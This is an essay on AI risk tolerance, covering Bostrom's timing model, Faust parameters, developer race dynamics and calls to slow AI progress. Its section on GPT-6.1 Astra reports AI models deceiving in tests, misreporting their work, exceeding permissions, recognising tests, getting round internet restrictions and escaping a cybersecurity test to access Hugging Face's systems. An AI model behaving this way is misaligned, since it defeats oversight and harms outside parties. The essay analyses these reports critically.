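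The public's tolerance of this risk is even harder to measure. In a 2025 poll for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, 64% of American adults said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. This suggests that most people want more caution, but it does not give a maximum acceptable risk, because "proven safe" could mean no risk at all or about the risk of taking a flight. A poll that asked for a percentage would have to state whether it meant the total danger or the amount that one project added, because the experiments about Harry suggest that people respond differently to the two.

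### Whether rules and review would help

People may disagree about civilian deaths partly because the rule is vague. Kremnitzer proposes replacing "not excessive" with a requirement that the realistic military advantage be significantly more important than the harm to civilians. He wants planners to express the advantage in lives saved wherever possible, and to ask what losses among their own civilians they would accept if an enemy had the same opportunity. Since courts have decided few cases, he suggests that experienced commanders, lawyers and judges hold mock trials to build up examples.

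These proposals are sensible, and the first two address sources of disagreement that the experiment left open, but the study did not test them. The existing evidence is mixed. Academics from outside the United States came close to the standard for acceptable agreement, which suggests that a shared outlook can reduce disagreement. Israeli and American officers, however, learn the same legal requirement and apply it differently, so mock trials might produce agreement within each army but not between them.

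Amichai Cohen, an expert on international law, thinks it is a mistake to look for a number. He would judge commanders by whether they gathered intelligence, planned to reduce civilian deaths, gave warnings where possible and investigated afterwards. He says that in the few cases where international courts have convicted anyone of violating proportionality, the defendants had failed to take all the available precautions, and that no court has convicted anyone for excessive harm alone. It is also much easier for reviewers to check whether a commander gave a warning than to judge whether 150 deaths were too many. The Israel Democracy Institute adds that such precautions reduce casualties, but the experiment cannot show this because it measured opinions about imaginary attacks. A commander may also take every precaution and still have to decide whether to launch an attack that would kill 150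 people.

*In Bello Proportionality*, a later article by some of the same researchers, suggests applying virtue ethics to the requirement, which emphasises the character of the person deciding. That may help armies choose whom to trust with these decisions, but two conscientious commanders could still set very different limits.

Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan retain the proportionality requirement because they think experts can reliably recognise extreme cases. In other cases, they suggest that states might refuse to attack when in doubt, though they accept that holding back can also lead to deaths. They would limit this policy to conflicts that do not threaten a state's existence. In conflicts that do, they think the state should act on its own best understanding of what is proportionate. Their proposal relies most heavily on unaided judgement when the stakes are highest, and nothing in their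 experiment suggests that experts would agree more closely then.

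## Weighing the benefits of advanced AI against catastrophe

Some of the people who fear that superintelligence could kill everyone also think it could cure the diseases that will otherwise kill most of us. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to work out how much of that danger would be worth accepting for the cures. He counts only effects on people alive now. He thinks developing superintelligence is more like having a dangerous operation for an otherwise fatal illness than like playing Russian roulette, the common comparison. About 170,000 people die every day, so doing without superintelligence isn't safe either.

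### Forty years or 1,400

The simplest version of his calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07%, which implies a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If launching has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises average life expectancy when

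(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97%. If success gave people only 60 years instead of 40, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

The general condition is

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence and m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, while q₀ and q₁ measure how good a year of life is in each case. At a constant death rate m, life expectancy is 1/m, so the main example's life expectancies of 40 and 1,400 years make m₀ 1/40 and m₁ 1/1,400. If success gave people 60 years instead, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if each year were also twice as good.

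Bostrom's 97% figure is the risk at which launching would stop raising average life expectancy on his assumptions. He does not offer it as an acceptable risk, and he writes that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". But his presentation is easy to misread, because the tables that list these limits are titled "Acceptable AI-risk" and the abstract calls high probabilities of catastrophe "often worth accepting".

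The calculation also doesn't account for how the deaths are spread. Bostrom notes that x could stand for the expected share of the population that dies. A 30% chance that everyone dies then counts the same as the certain death of 30% of people, if the survivors live equally long. Few people would agree to kill 2.4 billion people so that the rest could live for centuries. Killing them deliberately does seem worse than letting a risky technology go ahead, but average lifespan doesn't reflect that difference, so it can't be the only consideration. Anyone who cares whether humanity survives also has a reason to think the 30% chance of extinction is worse, since the certain death of 30% would leave 5.6 billion people alive.

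### When to launch

Developers could also wait while safety research reduces the danger. In Bostrom's timing model, the chance that a launch causes catastrophe starts at p₀ and falls by a fraction g each year. If r = −ln(1 − g), the chance after t years is p₀e^(−rt), and the average person can expect to live for

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

more years. The part before the plus sign is the time people live while they wait. The part after it multiplies the chance of surviving the wait by the chance of a safe launch and by the 1,400 years that would follow. The best launch time is

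t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or immediately, if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. With a starting risk of 50%, the formula gives these results:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

The best delay is short when safety research is either very fast, because the work is soon done, or very slow, because waiting barely reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, about a fifth of the people alive at the start die during the 9.4-year wait. Waiting is still worthwhile because each person has a 64% chance of surviving both the wait and the launch, compared with 50% for an immediate launch.

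These delays are probably too short even on Bostrom's own terms. To match an average of 40 remaining years, he assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, which would be about 200 million people in the first year. But his figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8%. Using that rate raises the best delay in the 10% case from 9 years to about 20. The right delay is probably between those two, because the people alive now will die at a higher rate as they age.

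Bostrom also drops the assumption that safety improves at a steady rate. He expects the fastest progress just after a system is ready to launch, when researchers can study the system itself and use it to help them. In his scenarios, a few weeks or months of very rapid progress are followed by about a year of fast progress, several years of moderate progress and then very little. The best plan is often to hurry until the system exists and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This plan depends on developers being willing and able to pause just when the system is most valuable to them. He accepts that competition may allow little time for a pause, and lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as by driving the work into secret military programmes.

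A pause also gives time for testing. Bostrom supposes that a new system's risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, and that its chance of failing each test equals that risk. The average risk is 50% before any test, and a single pass lowers it to about 20%. The best policy is then to launch sooner after passes and wait longer after failures. Häggström doubts that real tests can provide such evidence, because a capable system might recognise a test and hide what it would do elsewhere. If dangerous systems passed as often as safe ones, a pass would leave the estimate at 50%.

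The case for hurrying also weakens if people can live longer without superintelligence. Bostrom imagines that researchers find a way to cut age-related decline by 90% within five years. Fifty more years of safety research would then lead to fewer deaths than ten years of waiting does at present, so it might make sense to postpone the launch for decades. He treats this as one of several variations, but it also bears on whether the launch is necessary. If ordinary medicine or narrower AI systems could deliver most of the extra years, they would be a less harmful means to the same end.

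### Distant years, gambles and growth

The figure of 97% depends on valuing a year in the distant future as much as next year. Bostrom also considers people who discount later years at a constant rate. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. At that rate, launching now is better than never launching only if the risk is below about 44%.

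The effect of discounting on the best launch date depends on how good life would be afterwards. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's formulas give these delays:

| Life after launch | No discounting | 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| As good as now | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| Twice as good | 9.2 years | 6.7 years |
| Good without limit | 9.1 years | 3.6 years |

If advanced AI would make life no better than it is now, the only reason to hurry is to gain years in the distant future, which count for less after discounting. If it would make life much better, an impatient person wants the improvement sooner. But in this example, even a limitless improvement does not justify launching immediately, because waiting makes people more likely to enjoy it.

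Most people are also averse to gambling with their lives. Bostrom observes that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. He models this aversion by making the value of x discounted, quality-adjusted years proportional to x^(1−γ), where a higher γ means more aversion to risk. At his middle value of 0.26, someone would accept the coin toss only if winning multiplied their discounted, quality-adjusted years by more than about 2.6. With a 3% discount rate and life twice as good after launch, this level of risk aversion lowers the highest risk at which launching now beats never launching from 72% to 61%.

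Bostrom concludes that even substantial risk aversion doesn't greatly change his results. However, his risk-aversion value of 0.26 comes from health economics, which deals with lives of ordinary length. People who would give up some safety for ten more years of life might value their thirteenth century of life very differently.

The economist Charles Jones asked in 2024 how much danger economic growth could justify. As Bostrom summarises his model, a utilitarian planner chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. If the yearly risk were 1%, the total risk would reach about 10% after ten years and 33% after forty. Jones found that the best time to stop depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable as people get richer. If AI also reduces mortality, the planner can accept a much higher total risk.

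Suppose, for illustration, that no amount of wealth could make life more than 25% better than it is now. Unlimited wealth would then justify at most a 20% chance of extinction, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. If AI also doubled everyone's remaining years, the limit would rise to 60%, because 0.4 × 1.25 × 2 = 1. Jones's planner counts economic benefits, which Hurka's rule excludes, but still accepts far less risk for wealth than for longer lives.

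### Who gains most from an early launch

People with different life expectancies can have sharply conflicting interests, which are lost when the calculation uses an average lifespan. Suppose a successful launch would give everyone 20 more years. Someone with 10 years left would gain on average from an immediate launch if the risk of catastrophe were below 67%, while someone with 60 years left would gain only if it were below 25%. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, ill or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable.

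Many theories of social policy give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Bostrom argues that this priority would shorten the best delay further, because the worse off have less to lose and many of them cannot wait. He says people in poor countries have fewer remaining years on average, because their lower life expectancy more than offsets their younger average age.

The "full cup" view, as Bostrom calls it, is that living much beyond 70 adds little to a person's life. It supports the opposite conclusion, that the best delay is much longer, because an 80-year-old has already had most of what matters, while a 20-year-old could lose 50 valuable years in a failed launch. Bostrom rejects the view because people may be confusing old age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would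 give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value the time they have left, but much weaker evidence that a person's 900th year would be worth as much as their 30th.

The argument for giving priority to the worse off also assumes they would share in the benefits. Bostrom accepts that the country leading AI development might gain more than others, but he does not analyze this. If the new treatments reached only rich countries, everyone else would bear the risk of extinction without gaining the extra years, and giving priority to the poor would be a reason to wait.

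### The taxi and the Faust parameter

Häggström begins by comparing Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to a taxi driver. You are in the taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead starts to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. You would refuse. Altman faces a similar choice when he decides whether to release a new AI model, though he doesn't ask the people it puts at risk. The model could do far more good than saving five minutes, but it could also kill eight billion people, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability.

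The passengers in the taxi lose almost nothing by waiting, whereas the patient in Bostrom's comparison is dying. If everyone in the taxi were gravely ill and the only cure were at a hospital across the bridge, a 1% risk might be worth taking. The medical comparison seems closer to the truth for people who are old or ill. It fits the young less well, because they are more like healthy relatives whom the surgeon insists on treating as well.

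Surgeons also need their patients' permission. Häggström's *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to the timing paper, calls that paper's silence about consent shockingly elitist. He thinks developers should have the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population. He also expects that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000, though this is a guess about public opinion. Consent is a problem for delaying superintelligence as well as for building it. If a majority who were in good health voted against it, dying people who wanted to take the chance would have to accept a decision they had opposed.

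Scott Aaronson would accept a 2% probability of extinction in exchange for continued AI development, a figure he calls his Faust parameter. He thinks each person should choose their own figure, and his partly reflects a hope that AI could protect humanity from other dangers. Häggström does not give his own figure, but says it is well below the current risk, which he puts above 10%. He thinks AI developers should have to show that the risk is small before they deploy a system.

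Häggström warns against applying the Faust parameter to each new AI model separately. If every release had an independent 2% chance of causing extinction, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 35 releases would be

1 − 0.98^35 ≈ 0.507

or slightly more than half. To keep the total at 2%, each of the 35 would have to carry a risk below about 1 in 1,700. The real risks may not be independent. If most of the danger came from one flaw that all the models shared, surviving the early releases would be some evidence that the later ones were safe, at least until the models became much more capable.

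Aaronson's 2% limit would allow 160 million expected deaths among eight billion people, by the same calculation that gave 8,000 for a one-in-a-million risk. A limit that sounds cautious next to 97% can therefore still permit an enormous expected loss. Accepting it would require an expected benefit at least as large, or ten times as large with the margin from the dam example.

### Counting future generations

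Someone who also counts future generations has more reason to wait. In the timing formula, delay is harmful because people die of ordinary causes in the meantime, but those deaths don't end humanity. Suppose we care only about whether humanity survives, and other dangers carry an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, which a successful launch would remove. If AI risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay is then about 38 years instead of 9, and the risk at launch is below 1%.

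This argument for delay needs a premise beyond impartial utilitarianism. An AI that killed everyone could go on to build a civilisation of its own, whereas an asteroid that killed everyone might leave none. If the members of the AI civilisation were conscious and lived well, an impartial utilitarian would have to count their lives too. The further premise could be that AI systems would not be conscious, that their lives would be much worse than ours, or that the survival of the human species matters in itself. Without such a premise, a utilitarian might mainly have to weigh the interests of people alive now, who could lose decades or centuries of life through delay.

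A utilitarian who is unsure about the value of AI minds may still favour delay. If an AI civilisation were equally likely to have as much value as ours or none, human extinction would on average lose half the value of humanity's future, far more than would be lost by waiting a few decades. But this assumes that an AI civilisation is unlikely to be better than ours. Someone who thought it equally likely to be better or worse would see no expected loss in replacing humanity, apart from what happened to the people alive at the time.

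Non-utilitarians can object that creating new lives does not make up for killing existing people. Preferring humanity's survival may also be a reasonable attachment rather than a prejudice. But anyone who relies on that attachment to argue for delay should say so, instead of presenting the argument as a neutral sum of well-being.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI had to decide whether to release GPT-6.1 Astra, an AI model designed to do complex tasks with little human help. Nobody intended a disaster, so under the doctrine of double effect, only the proportionality condition could count against the release.

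OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond what it was permitted to do. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it sometimes turned to outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe. The model was also better at finishing difficult tasks, and Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a choice between greater persistence and preventing unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, called this kind of decision "a trade-off" and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

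Jain's explanation is a judgement of proportion, but it compares how useful the model is with how reliably it stays within its instructions. It does not mention a probability of catastrophe, unlike the numerical limits discussed above:

| Limit | What it applies to | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 1,400-year lives | Chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone | About 97% |
| Bostrom, 1,400-year lives with 3% discounting | The same | About 44% |
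| Bostrom, 60-year lives | The same | About 33% |
| Aaronson's Faust parameter | Chance that continued AI development causes extinction | 2% |
| OpenAI's "bar" for GPT-6.1 Astra | Staying within scope and reporting work honestly | None given |

None of these probabilities could have settled OpenAI's decision. The timing paper's limits apply to launching superintelligence, and Aaronson's applies to AI development as a whole. To use any of them, OpenAI would have needed to know how much this one release added to the total danger.

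OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that the earlier model can fill in online forms, update customer records and organise a calendar, and that it has helped to solve open problems in mathematics. Saving office workers time can help to justify a risk of inconvenience or financial loss, but not a risk of mass death. Progress towards curing diseases could be weighed against deaths, but only to the extent that this release would have brought cures closer. Customers could still use GPT-6 Astra, so the benefit at stake was this release's improvement over that model until OpenAI had something better to offer.

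The delay turned out to be 50 days. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Suppose, very generously to the case for releasing GPT-6.1, that shelving it delayed life-saving superintelligence by all 50 days. At 170,000 deaths a day, 8.5 million people would die because of the delay. That is about 0.1% of the world's eight billion people, so shelving the model would still save lives on average if releasing it would have added more than about 1 in 940 to the chance of extinction. With the tenfold margin for causing harm, OpenAI could have released the model only if the added risk was below about 1 in 9,400. The real delay to any cure was surely much shorter, which would make the acceptable risk smaller still.

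The margin may be too strict if the people in danger are also the people who would benefit, as in the version of the dam case where the water runs through the town. But an AI agent can also endanger people who don't use it. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's customers can weigh an agent's usefulness against its faults and stop using it, but outsiders to the test, such as Hugging Face, don't have that choice.

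OpenAI has some fixed thresholds based on what an AI model can do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, meaning that with suitable tools it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), OpenAI's rules call for halting further development of such a model until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. Like the special protection for dams in the law of war, this rule depends on how much harm is possible and does not require anyone to estimate how likely that harm is.

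Such a threshold is practical because testers can check a capability more easily than they can estimate the chance of extinction. Deciding whether the safeguards are good enough still requires a judgement about the remaining risk. Tests can inform that judgement, but they cannot show that the risk is small enough, given the stakes. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond their intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Yet Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. Even 300 test runs without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of 1%, and the rate might be higher in situations the test left out.

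OpenAI's later decisions make its bar harder to interpret. In October it released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model that also meets the Critical cybersecurity threshold. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI claims that Terra is more likely than the previous Terra model to stay within scope and be honest about its limitations. OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable systems after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. Bloomberg reports that training resumed only after OpenAI cut off the models' internet access. These precautions fit the necessity requirement well because they reduce a danger without giving up the whole project.

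GPT-6.2 Astra is a less clear case. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety report, which found that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment (how far a system acts as people intend). But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly for a similar fault. The omissions may have been less serious in GPT-6.2 Astra, or OpenAI may have accepted them for the sake of a more useful product. Outsiders cannot tell which from the comparison alone. The report also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, so similar scores are weaker evidence that it will behave equally well in use.

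## Arguments from what rival AI developers will do

OpenAI's competitors kept releasing models while it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A company in OpenAI's position may conclude that its own restraint does little good, or even that a careful developer should build dangerous AI because a less careful one otherwise will. If that argument is sound, a project whose risks look disproportionate when considered alone could still be the lesser evil.

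### What the argument assumes

The argument needs four premises:

1. Other developers will build dangerous AI whether or not the careful one does.
2. The total risk is lower if the careful developer builds it too.
3. A developer may expose people to some risk in order to spare them a larger one from somebody else.
4. No less harmful way of lowering the risk would work as well.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has defended the second premise at length. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that the danger from AI depends on how developers train, test and guard their models, so building it is not like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks a careful company can make its rivals more careful by publishing safety techniques and attracting the best staff, which he calls the "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the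 companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. He argues that Anthropic could in this way lower the overall risk "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist".

Amodei's baseline is a world without Anthropic. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10% in that world and 8% with Anthropic, whose own models account for three of the eight percentage points. The risk from everyone else then falls from ten points to five. Among eight billion people, Anthropic causes 240 million expected deaths and prevents 400 million, which is less than twice as many and well short of the tenfold margin.

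Anthropic can reasonably reply that the same people face both risks, as they did when the dam's water ran through the town itself. If the figures were right, the company's existence would lower everyone's risk from 10% to 8%, so each person would have a reason to want it to exist.

But they may not be right. Amodei accepts that a leading company has more influence on its rivals but "also accelerates the field". If Anthropic's presence raised the risk from everyone else to eight points instead of five, the total would be 11%, and Anthropic would have made things worse. thezvi objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards safety, and that even the best current safety standards are woefully inadequate. Amodei's evidence from recruitment suggests that good practices spread, but it doesn't measure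 how much Anthropic speeds up its competitors.

Each developer also has to judge whether it is more careful than its rivals. Häggström worries that ambition makes Amodei prone to motivated reasoning, and points out that intelligence does not reliably protect against it. Every competing company has some reason to believe it would handle the technology better than the others.

### Promises that depend on competitors

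Anthropic's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk used to commit the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other companies did. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped that approach in February because of what the company calls a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

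An appendix sets out how the company will respond to its competitors:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is about to develop one | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay as needed to do so |
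| A competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

A "highly capable" model is roughly one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

None of these commitments requires Anthropic to delay when a careless competitor is close behind, which is the situation the argument about rivals is meant for and the one where the total danger may be greatest. Anthropic does promise to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and on whether the benefits to the world justify those risks. This commits it to judging proportionality, which is weaker than a commitment to stop. The version that took effect in July 2026 still has an appendix on competitors.

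The older policy also had a weakness. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, explains that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare a model dangerous, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. A conditional promise that a company keeps may be more useful than a strict one that it avoids triggering. But the condition also has a drawback, because a competitor that might have been willing to pause now knows that Anthropic's delay could end as soon as someone catches up.

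Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. In April 2025, however, the company said it "may adjust our requirements" if another company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the situation had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and that it would still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

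The conditions rule out a secret or careless change, but OpenAI would measure the extra risk against a baseline in which the other company's system was already available. If ten companies did this in turn and each added a tenth of a percentage point to the risk of extinction, each might call its own addition too small to matter. Yet each would add eight million expected deaths, for a total of 80 million.

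### Two developers who are both right

Suppose developers A and B each decide whether to build superintelligence, without knowing what the other will do. The chance of catastrophe depends on both choices:

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 1% | 10% |
| A builds | 10% | 8% |

These invented figures assume that Amodei is right about the Race to the Top, so two developers who copy each other's safeguards are less dangerous than one working alone. If B builds, A can say that by building too it lowers the risk from 10% to 8%, and B can say the same if A builds. But together they have raised the risk to 8%, from the 1% it would be if neither built. Each is right about its own effect only because it takes the other's decision to build as given, and the other made that decision for the same reason.

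Derek Parfit discussed a simpler case of this kind, in which two people shoot a man at the same moment and either shot alone would have killed him, so neither makes him worse off than he would otherwise have been. Parfit concluded that we must also consider the effects of what people do together. A and B together add seven percentage points of risk, or 560 million expected deaths. To justify that, they would have to appeal to the benefits of AI rather than to each other's actions.

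Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by building, whatever the other side does. The table does not fit that description if the developers care only about safety, because A raises the risk from 1% to 10% by building when B holds back. A would do that only if it valued winning more than avoiding the nine extra percentage points of risk. Developers who mean what they say about safety therefore have a trust problem, which is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma.

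How much trust A needs is a matter of arithmetic. If q is the probability that B holds back, the risk in percentage points is

- if A holds back: 1 × q + 10 × (1 − q) = 10 − 9q
- if A builds: 10 × q + 8 × (1 − q) = 8 + 2q

Joining a race already under way lowers the risk by only two percentage points, while starting one raises it by nine. Holding back is therefore safer whenever q, the probability that B holds back, is above 2/11, or about 18%. So A should hold back even if B is 80% likely to build.

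It is harder to trust that competitors will all hold back when there are more of them. If the risk falls only when every competitor holds back, q is the probability that they all do. With five independent competitors who are each 80% likely to hold back, q is about 33%, which is above the threshold. If each is 70% likely, q is about 17%, just below it. Different figures in the table would change the threshold, but "a rival will probably build it" is never enough to settle the matter.

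A defender of building can reply that some competitors will build regardless of what anyone else does. If a government is determined to build superintelligence, A can treat that choice as fixed and consider only the right-hand column of the table. But A would need evidence that the government is determined, and that A's own progress is not part of the reason. If a company announces that it will build because its rivals will, it may also convince those rivals that holding back is pointless.

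### Dirty hands

Even if a developer has the right figures, it may be wrong to take part. Thomas Hill observes in *Moral Purity and the Lesser Evil* that nature could still force hard choices on people in a world where everyone was fully conscientious, but nobody there would have to do a lesser evil to prevent someone else from doing a greater one. Unlike the dam operator, who faces a flood, an AI developer faces other people who might be persuaded or regulated, so it has more to try before it can claim that joining them is necessary. As the payoff table shows, however, two developers who both mean well can still end up racing if neither knows what the other intends.

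In 1973 Bernard Williams described George, a chemist who badly needs a job and is offered one in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to another chemist who will pursue the research with more zeal. A utilitarian would say that George should obviously accept. Williams disagreed, because he thought utilitarianism makes people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. George would have to abandon one of his deepest convictions merely because of what someone else would do in his place, which Williams called an attack on George's integrity.

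Critics usually reply that George is protecting his conscience at the expense of the people the weapons may kill. Williams did not think integrity always takes priority. In a companion case, a traveller called Jim can save 19 of 20 prisoners by shooting one of them himself, and Williams thought he probably should. The danger from advanced AI could be large enough to override a researcher's scruples in the same way. The researcher's beliefs also matter. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within ten years, so he isn't betraying his convictions by building it.

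George's case supports AI companies less than it first appears to. He would do good by taking the laboratory job because the research would go more slowly with him than with his replacement. A company whose influence depends on being near the front has to work about as fast as its competitors. George's case would be a closer match if he could restrain the laboratory only by becoming its most productive chemist.

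In *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship*, based on a 1964 lecture, Hannah Arendt warned that "those who choose the lesser evil forget very quickly that they chose evil". She was referring to people who cooperated with the Nazis to prevent something worse. The regime introduced its measures against the Jews gradually, and at each stage people argued that refusing to cooperate would make matters worse, until nothing worse was possible.

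The warning applies to any organisation that makes one compromise after another, though building AI is not comparable to that crime. Each compromise can become the baseline for judging the next. A company that weakens a safeguard to match a competitor may come to see the weaker safeguard as normal, and ask only whether the next change is small.

Compromise may still be right despite Arendt's warning, since someone who resigns may leave the decision to worse people. But her warning suggests that those who compromise should keep a public record of what they have given up and say in advance what would make them stop. Anthropic's risk reports could serve as part of that record. Amodei writes that he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". thezvi complains that Amodei does not explain why he believes this, or why he expects to find out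 in time if he is wrong.

### The calls to slow down

Anthropic has said that a pause by a single company would only "change who the front-runner is" (quoted in Downes, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). If so, the obvious alternative is for everyone to slow down together. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published in July by employees of leading AI companies, asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a joint slowdown. Its 1,386 signatories warn that AI may soon automate AI research and advance beyond human understanding or control, and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

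The statement calls for a way to slow automated research but doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet, which helped people with different views to sign. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful. He signed anyway because he would rather have a plan than panic in a crisis.

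In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and called for companies to slow the improvement of AI capabilities. His reasons were that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits, and that their governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thought even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk.

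Sam Altman agreed, and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk also backed Amodei, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow and companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about agents that escape during internal tests, like those that attacked Hugging Face.

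Governments were less receptive. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that Donald Trump refused to slow down because America was ahead of China, adding that "whoever wins AI, wins". Beijing dismissed the proposals as fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called them an attempt to hold back China's AI through technological barriers. It had some grounds for saying so, because Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips from China so that a slowdown doesn't let China overtake the United States, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains. Export controls are a mild way to stop a rival, since they kill nobody, but they make it harder to persuade that rival to cooperate.

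Other opponents doubt that any agreement could be verified. Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* argues that inspectors could not check what China's companies were doing, so a pact would slow only the United States. It also asks what to tell a man with advanced cancer whose treatment a committee has delayed. Bostrom's calculations are meant to measure the harm from that kind of delay. The difficulty of verification is a good reason not to sign a pact today, but also a reason to develop the tools that the July statement requests.

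Amodei's interests are another reason for suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking the company public, and that supervisors in banks are effective only because governments can impose serious penalties. Karpf's objection is a strong reason to give enforcement power to somebody other than the companies, although a proposal can be right even if it benefits the person who makes it.

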